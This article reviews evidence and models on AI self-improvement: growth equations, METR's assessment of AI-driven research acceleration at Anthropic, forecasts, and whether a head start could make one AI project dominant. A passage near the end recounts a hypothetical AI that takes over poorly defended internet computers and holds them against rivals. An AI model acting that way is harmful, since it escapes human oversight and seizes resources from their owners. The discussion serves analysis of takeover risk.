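Evaluation seems especially important because the growth equations mostly leave it out. In those equations, research effort produces progress, but in the experiments with self-rewriting programs, much of the effort went into finding out whether a change helped at all. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement could stall or go backward if evaluation does not keep up.

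To illustrate the friction about concepts, they imagine training a present-day model on a huge amount of text whose only science predates Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. Human scientists also took centuries and many experiments to get there, so the example doesn't show that AI lacks some special ability. But if further progress in AI requires new concepts that only physical experiments can confirm, those experiments would limit the speed of the whole loop.

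### What is measured and what is assumed

The growth of software efficiency is the best-measured quantity in these models, but it is still uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match the basic text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other methods give higher figures, and Tadepalli finds that published estimates differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's model, better knowledge of this growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

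The returns to research effort were estimated from human research during a period when computing power was growing. The estimate also gives only the ratio of λ to β, while the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, returns are 1.4 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. Returns are also 1.4 if λ = 0.14 and β = 0.1, but each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last, and the acceleration would be hard to notice for years.

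Most of the rest is assumption. The models usually keep λ and β constant, although both would probably change as AI replaced people. The software-only models also keep computing power fixed, so they probably underestimate the speed of growth, since companies would keep buying chips. To estimate capability growth, Tadepalli had to assume a particular mathematical shape for how many research tasks take a very long time. No one has measured the minimum generation time or how far software is from its limits.

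According to Ord, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on what happens at every later level of capability. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, it would look explosive but never reach an asymptote. Measurements can still show whether progress is speeding up and whether the rounds are getting shorter.

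*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the existing evidence for high returns is suggestive but weak, and calls for targeted experiments. A commenter doubted this approach and preferred to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty learning on the job. AI companies could also help by publishing data they already have or could collect. Ord wants them to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast the companies' algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

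## What has been measured inside AI companies, and what experts forecast

Some of the figures needed for the growth models came out in 2026, mostly from Anthropic. The company published data on how its staff use its AI models, then let outside evaluators spend eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up its research.

### How a model helps to build the next one

A round of improvement starts when a researcher has an idea, such as a different way to select training data, and describes it to an AI agent. The agent writes the code, hands parts of the job to other agents, runs a small experiment and reports the result. The researcher decides whether to believe the result and what to try next. Successful ideas go into a large training run, and employees then use the finished model, sometimes before its public release, to work on its successor.

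Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The extra code also created a bottleneck, because people could not review it as fast as Claude wrote it.

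Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how slow the original code is, so they don't mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

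Anthropic also tested whether models can choose the next step in research. It found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, gave models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models can catch some human mistakes, but these results don't show that they have better judgment overall. TasteVal and Epoch AI's test also suggest that models are weak at finding new directions.

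A broader measure is how much of the work AI does with little help. GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier. According to the paper, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

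The rise from 1% to 26% is very fast, but it doesn't mean research became 26 times as fast. If AI instantly did 26% of a fixed amount of work while people did the other 74% at their old pace, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller if many of the tasks were ones nobody would have bothered to do by hand. OpenAI's statement is even harder to convert into a speedup because it doesn't give AI's share of the work. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covers an October report on how these companies are working toward self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

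### What employees say about their own speed

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that a literal fourfold gain would help as much as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour of the day, including time for meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely, and Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

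There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models of that time was very low, but did not think the report had established this.

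By October, Anthropic staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls were reporting an average speedup of about 12 times. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this speedup applies to people's own tasks, and that a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run. Code output is a less subjective measure. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

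### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether this help produces better models sooner. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives the main details. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

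The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
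| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If the main figure is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. But the 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. These assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. Suppose scores on a test rise one level in the first year and two in the second. Progress has sped up only if each later level is about as big a step as the first, and the scores alone may not show whether it is. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so there is no strong reason to dismiss the low end of the range.

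According to Bot Mutiny, the figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one unusually large advance and progress then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that public models alone could support this account, with the jump at Claude Mythos. But adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which counts against it. There could still have been both a jump and a lasting speedup. dprkay (2026), in a pseudonymous forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate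 matched METR's graph quite well.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate has doubled, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

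The 80% figure is the most important for self-improvement and the hardest for outsiders to check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

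METR's judgment is more credible because it kept control of its conclusions and disclosed a conflict of interest. It reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

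The doubling matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that level. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires progress to reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

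METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

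Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If models come close to the maximum score on most tests, an index built from those tests could level off even while the models improve faster than ever.

### Why a doubling is not yet compounding

A system can make research twice as fast without setting off an accelerating loop. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index and now gain 20. If they keep gaining 20, AI has given the company a single, lasting boost. If the gains rise to 30 and then 45, each generation seems to be helping more than the last. METR's estimate compares the average rates in two periods, so it can't be used to distinguish between these cases.

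The doubling suggests that AI is helping researchers much more than twofold. Cotra assumes that training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double to four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple what they did before. Algorithmic progress depends on research labor and on computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments get no extra computing power, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor.

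Using a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that labor initially increased by a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the factor of 12 in the staff polls, but both figures are so rough that their agreement is weak support for either.

By the same arithmetic, the speedup would be hard to continue. Progress at four times the old rate would total eight units, and algorithms would have to contribute seven of them. This would take 49 times the original labor, over five times as much as the first doubling took, even if ideas got no harder to find. AI might supply that much labor, but a company would need a large further gain to get the next doubling.

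Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings say about each.

1. **More capable AI supplies more research labor.** Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a year of improvement seems to have added so much labor.
2. **More labor produces more effective research, even without a matching rise in computing power.** He finds this only slightly more likely than before. The doubling counts against the view that extra labor barely helps, but a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace.
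3. **More effective research produces more capable AI.** This link looks a little stronger, since some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

Davidson concludes that progress is more likely to accelerate than he had thought, but that it "could still go either way". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives more weight to METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year. That finding supports the case for acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, and a constraint that takes more than a year to appear could still stop the self-improvement loop.

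To show compounding, METR or someone else would have to repeat the measurement over several generations of models, using tests that the models are not close to mastering. The rate of progress would have to keep rising after the evaluators adjusted for growth in staff and in compute for training and experiments. They would also have to show that the rise came from better models, not just from employees learning to use the existing ones. Published generation times would also help.

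The closest thing to a repeated measurement is a pair of rough estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's findings that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. One version of their model assumes a figure of 1.2 for May. If both figures are right, AI's contribution grew very quickly in six months. But an error of a few tenths in either would greatly change the trend, and two estimates are too few to tell whether it will last.

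### What forecasters expect

Surveys show what AI researchers expected before this evidence existed. The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known one in 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. The 69-year gap between such similar milestones suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers.

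The survey also presented an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. Publishing AI papers doesn't make someone good at predicting economic growth, and most respondents had no access to data from inside the leading companies, so their answers are best read as a record of opinion in 2023.

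*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, started from something easier to measure, the length of the research projects that AI agents can complete. It noted that if trends held, agents might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade. Forecasters who follow the subject closely have since made their estimates much earlier.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published more detail than most about how its forecasts have changed. It uses two milestones. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead,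 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) before its response to METR in November.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February | Kwa | AI automates 99% of AI research and development around 2032 |
| April | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Lifland and colleagues | Dates change little, becoming slightly earlier |
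| November | Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

In November, the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Until then, even Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group's August model had greatly underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November. Other forecasters had also expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

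The November forecast is based on several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the staff's estimates of their speedup gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on the share of automated work gives late 2027. The group also reran its earlier model, keeping only the simulated histories that matched the speedup of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027. These results look consistent, but they all depend heavily on recent data from one company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps, or METR gave AI too much credit, several of the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

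The forecasters have been right that AI would improve quickly, and recently it has improved faster than they expected. But nobody has a record of successfully predicting intelligence explosions. Sarma and colleagues emphasize that too few AGI forecasts can be checked yet to show who is reliable, and that well-informed people in the same organization still disagree widely. They suggest watching for particular events. For example, if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off.

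### The September warning and its critics

In a paper published on September 28, GovAI warned governments that an intelligence explosion could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's contributors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In May, Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%.

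The paper's main argument is that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, whereas companies could run enough copies of an automated researcher to equal millions more. According to the paper, the evidence that the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns is preliminary. Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders can't, so their concern is more informative, but their companies also benefit when people believe their products are extremely powerful.

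The contributors want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and to require reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities improve and how the companies divide their research spending. They also propose a limit on how fast capabilities may grow and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. The reports would be useful even if no intelligence explosion is coming, because they would provide the repeated measurements that are now missing.

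In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued that a company like Intel is already a kind of superhuman intelligence. It combines thousands of skilled people with huge amounts of computing power, and it uses its own chips to design better ones. This loop had run for decades without an intelligence explosion. Naam also argued that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow faster than the intelligence of the designer. If a mind twice as capable takes four times as much research to design, the returns to research effort are 0.5, below the threshold of 1.

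METR's findings weaken the comparison with Intel. Faster chips helped engineers simulate and check designs, but people still had to come up with the designs, and chip progress stayed fairly steady. At Anthropic, AI now does a growing share of the research work, and the pace seems to have roughly doubled in a year. The point about difficulty has held up better. Estimates of the returns in software range from below the threshold to well above it, and we can't tell from a single doubling which side the returns will be on once AI has done most of the easy work.

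## Whether a head start could make one system dominant

If self-improvement compounds, a small head start could become a large advantage. Suppose two projects follow the same curve of rising capability and one is three months ahead. The table shows how much more capable the leader is.

| How capability grows | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 1.4 times |
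| Doubles every month | 8 times |
| Hyperbolic, with the leader 0.5 years from the asymptote | 1.5 times |
| Hyperbolic, with the leader 0.05 years (18 days) from it | 6 times |
| Hyperbolic, with the leader 0.01 years (4 days) from it | 26 times |

In the first two rows, the growth rate is constant and so is the leader's advantage. The other rows use the growth equation with an exponent of 2, which makes capability inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. When the leader has 0.05 years left, the follower has 0.30, so the leader is six times as capable.

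The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises only while growth is speeding up, and it falls when growth slows. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and that capability doubles every month until a project meets some obstacle, and every six months after that. When the leader meets the obstacle, it is eight times as capable as the follower. When the follower reaches the same obstacle three months later, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable.

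If Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR estimates, a lead of any given length would be somewhat more valuable. For example, if the doubling time of capability fell from a year to six months, a project three months ahead would be 1.4 times as capable as its rival instead of 1.2 times, which is still far from dominance. This example leaves out how the projects might affect each other through copying, trading or sabotage.

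### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an intelligence explosion would be local, with one project outgrowing the rest of the world, or spread through the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools that help improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools that improve one another are common, but he thought the bursts of progress they produce usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

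The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead in one of the most important technologies of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. He argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

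Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to be a fair test, because a computer mouse doesn't improve the brain that designs the next tool. He also thought a few deep insights could be worth more than any number of small ones. Human brains have much the same design as chimpanzee brains, yet humans took over the planet, and chimpanzees could not copy the improvement or trade for it.

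He added that unless diminishing returns cancelled the feedback almost exactly, progress would either stall or accelerate too fast for rivals to match. The growth models weaken this argument, because exponents just below and just above the threshold give similar growth over the first ten doublings. A rival three months behind could stay fairly close in either case.

Hanson thought a mind's capability comes mostly from its content, meaning its knowledge and skills, and he admired Lenat's Cyc project for taking this seriously. He thought no single team could write all that content, so he expected projects that shared it and adopted common standards to beat those that tried to make everything themselves, much as a modern company buys most of its parts. Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs might be unable to use one another's knowledge, just as nobody can move a skill directly from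 one brain to another.

Hanson has been closer to the truth so far. Companies train language models on text that millions of people wrote, and they reuse one another's published methods. Yudkowsky was right that developers of different systems rarely swap learned parts, but they haven't needed to, because each can train its own model on much the same material. But he was mainly concerned with systems that do most of their own research, so the record is only a partial test of his view.

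Hanson also listed factors that affect how far ahead the winner of any product race finishes. The margin tends to be larger when competitors have unequal resources, when one win helps secure the next, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms need inputs from one another. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

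Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this, and didn't see why AIs would build on their gains more than human teams do. Much of the disagreement is about this point, because if each gain feeds back strongly and quickly, the leader could advance further before a leak helps anyone else.

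Even strong feedback inside one project might not make it dominant, because self-improvement also has to be the fastest way to build a better AI. Suppose that capability is the square root of the product of hardware and algorithms. The project has to buy the hardware but can write the algorithms itself, and each grows in proportion to the effort spent on it. The project then progresses fastest by spending half its effort on earning money for hardware, whatever the hardware costs. The leader therefore depends on customers and chip factories that also deal with its rivals. It could still pull far ahead by keeping its algorithms secret, but if it licensed them, anyone with enough hardware could build an equally capable AI.

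### How long technological leads have lasted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with how long rivals took to match important technologies in the past. The table gives dates for some of those technologies.

| Technology | First | Nearest rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 (a more limited design) | 9 months |
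| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 (without reaching orbit) | Under a month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Bostrom concluded that the leader in such races is typically a few months to a few years ahead. With a lead of that size, a takeoff would probably involve only one project if it lasted weeks and several if it lasted decades. A takeoff of intermediate length could involve one or several.

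A head start can be decisive even when it is shorter than the takeoff. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start would become superintelligent in month 12, while its rival would not reach the self-improving stage until month 15.

The historical gaps are a rough guide at best. There are few cases, and they involve governments building large physical systems, which are slower to copy than software. The length of the gap also depended on how much progress the rival had already made. The United States had its own satellite program when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so it could follow within months. The Soviet bomb program had help from spies inside the American one, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and its first bomb closely followed an American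 design. That bomb still came four years after the first American one, partly because the Soviet Union had to build reactors to make the plutonium.

A project might also get ahead through one sudden jump. AI Impacts studied 38 technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten events had each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the George Washington Bridge and a superconductor discovered in 1987. AI Impacts mostly chose trends in which somebody suspected a jump, so its results don't show how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

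Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case, increasing the energy released per unit of weight by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace would have. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. An AI model could likewise make a large leap on a benchmark but cost so much to run that its owner could afford only a few copies.

A jump above the past trend also does not necessarily give its developers a lasting lead over rivals. The 1987 superconductor worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones, but other laboratories reproduced it within weeks. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span, but this gave its builders no power over others. None of the ten jumps came from a technology that was improving itself. The study is good evidence that progress is sometimes abrupt, but it gives little reason to expect one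 project to keep sole control of an abrupt advance.

### The gaps between AI developers

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, so a company could have led for longer by replacing its own top model with a better one.

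In October 2026, three companies were almost level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was five points above the previous record and above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that this is only one data point. The result is consistent with Anthropic starting to pull away, but also with a single strong release.

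The leader can also differ by field. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). For self-improvement, a lead in software engineering or experimental research might matter more than the highest overall score.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and measured the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind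 by then.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, slightly more than at its previous check in October 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tests in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

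These gaps are mostly shorter than those in the arms races, so a takeoff would have to be quicker to make one AI developer dominant. They are also some evidence against strong local growth, since AI has been doing more and more of the research at the leading companies, yet several of them are still close together. This evidence is limited because, as the opening example shows, two projects on a hyperbolic curve would also have looked close until shortly before the asymptote.

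The comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. A company with a strong reason to hide its progress could be much further ahead than its products suggest, in which case the gap between public models would give little warning of what was coming.

Computing power is less evenly distributed than capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This inequality may matter more as AI takes over research, because computing power would then determine how many researchers a country has as well as how many experiments they can run.

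### What shrinks a lead

A rival can catch up by hiring the leader's employees, who bring ideas and practical knowledge, including which approaches failed. It can also use published research, which describes the methods but often leaves out the details that make them work. If it can get access to the leader's model, it can train its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the skill but doesn't reveal how the leader produced it.

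Theft can transfer much more at once, because someone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought American work on AI safety would be mostly irrelevant if others could steal an AGI's weights.

But a thief still needs chips to run the model and a research program to develop the next one. Suppose capability doubles every month and a rival steals the leader's current model. If the rival can't improve it at all, the leader will be eight times as capable as the rival after three months. If the rival has enough chips and skilled staff to improve the model at the leader's pace, it will stay level. Theft is therefore most useful to a project that was already close to the leader.

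Secrecy blocks some of these channels, especially if a company keeps its best model for internal use. Nobody outside can imitate the model's answers or use it to write better training code. But the company loses income that it needs for chips, along with what it would have learned from millions of users. It would have good reason to keep selling the model if it expected a long takeoff, but might decide it no longer needed customers if it expected to finish within weeks.

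Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, modeled how such exchanges affect the growth of several projects at once. For a single project, he defines a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in later rounds. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R is 0.75 and improvements fade. If the company got better at using what its AI produced, so that χ rose to 0.8, R would be 1.2 and improvements would grow.

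When there are several projects, each can benefit from the others' improvements. Suppose that an improvement worth one unit at laboratory A leads to 0.7 units at A and 0.4 at laboratory B in the next round, and vice versa. Alone, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7, and its improvements die out. Together, they turn one unit into 1.1, then 1.21, and so on. An industry can therefore have runaway growth even if no company could sustain it alone. In Burtsev's terms, this happens when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transfers (here 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1) is greater than 1.

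He then compared three situations by simulation.

| Situation | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem with strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition between blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The gaps between the closed laboratories gradually widened because each kept most of its gains. The open ecosystem went from AGI to superintelligence fastest, despite the lowest research effort, because every project built on the others' work. This suggests a difficult tradeoff, since the sharing that stops one project from getting far ahead could also shorten the takeoff for everyone.

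The years in the table are not forecasts, because all the parameters that distinguish the three situations are illustrative. Burtsev also changed the effort, the delay and the pattern of transfers together, so nobody can tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from openness. The mathematical result, that a group can cross the threshold when none of its members has, is more reliable. Someone who measured only the feedback inside each company could miss the group's crossing.

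### From capability to power

A system that thinks much better than its rivals still has to turn its ideas into money, weapons or control of institutions. Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail* asserts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. Such claims often leave out how long it would take to build what is needed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an essay in which JS Denain and Anson Ho make this criticism of predictions that automated research will rapidly lead to nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft. They want forecasters to state what abilities they assume AI will have, then work out in engineering terms what someone could build with those abilities.

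The physical economy changes slowly compared with a fast takeoff. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing power the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. A leader could get computing power faster by outbidding others for existing chips, but a lead of a few weeks is too short to build a chip factory or equip an army. Better designs would speed up construction somewhat, though factories also need materials, electricity and machines from other companies.

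Digital forms of power need much less construction. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. Rivals cannot use a computer that one AI controls, whereas several companies can use a better lawn mower design at once. A short lead could matter a great deal if it let the leader seize something that others could not take back.

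Some of the relevant skills have already spread beyond the leading companies. In Epoch AI's controlled tests, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using published security fixes that had not yet reached users. This is a serious danger, but it doesn't give a single project control, because many people can run the model. To gain control, the leader would need methods of attack that its rivals could neither use nor defend against, and would have to keep that advantage long enough to use it.

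The American monopoly on nuclear weapons shows that even a long lead in a powerful weapon doesn't guarantee domination. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but it had few at first, and a war to control the Soviet Union would have caused enormous losses. It instead proposed international control of atomic energy. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts, the plan failed when Stalin recognized that the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted. Whether the United States could have dominated the world is still speculation.

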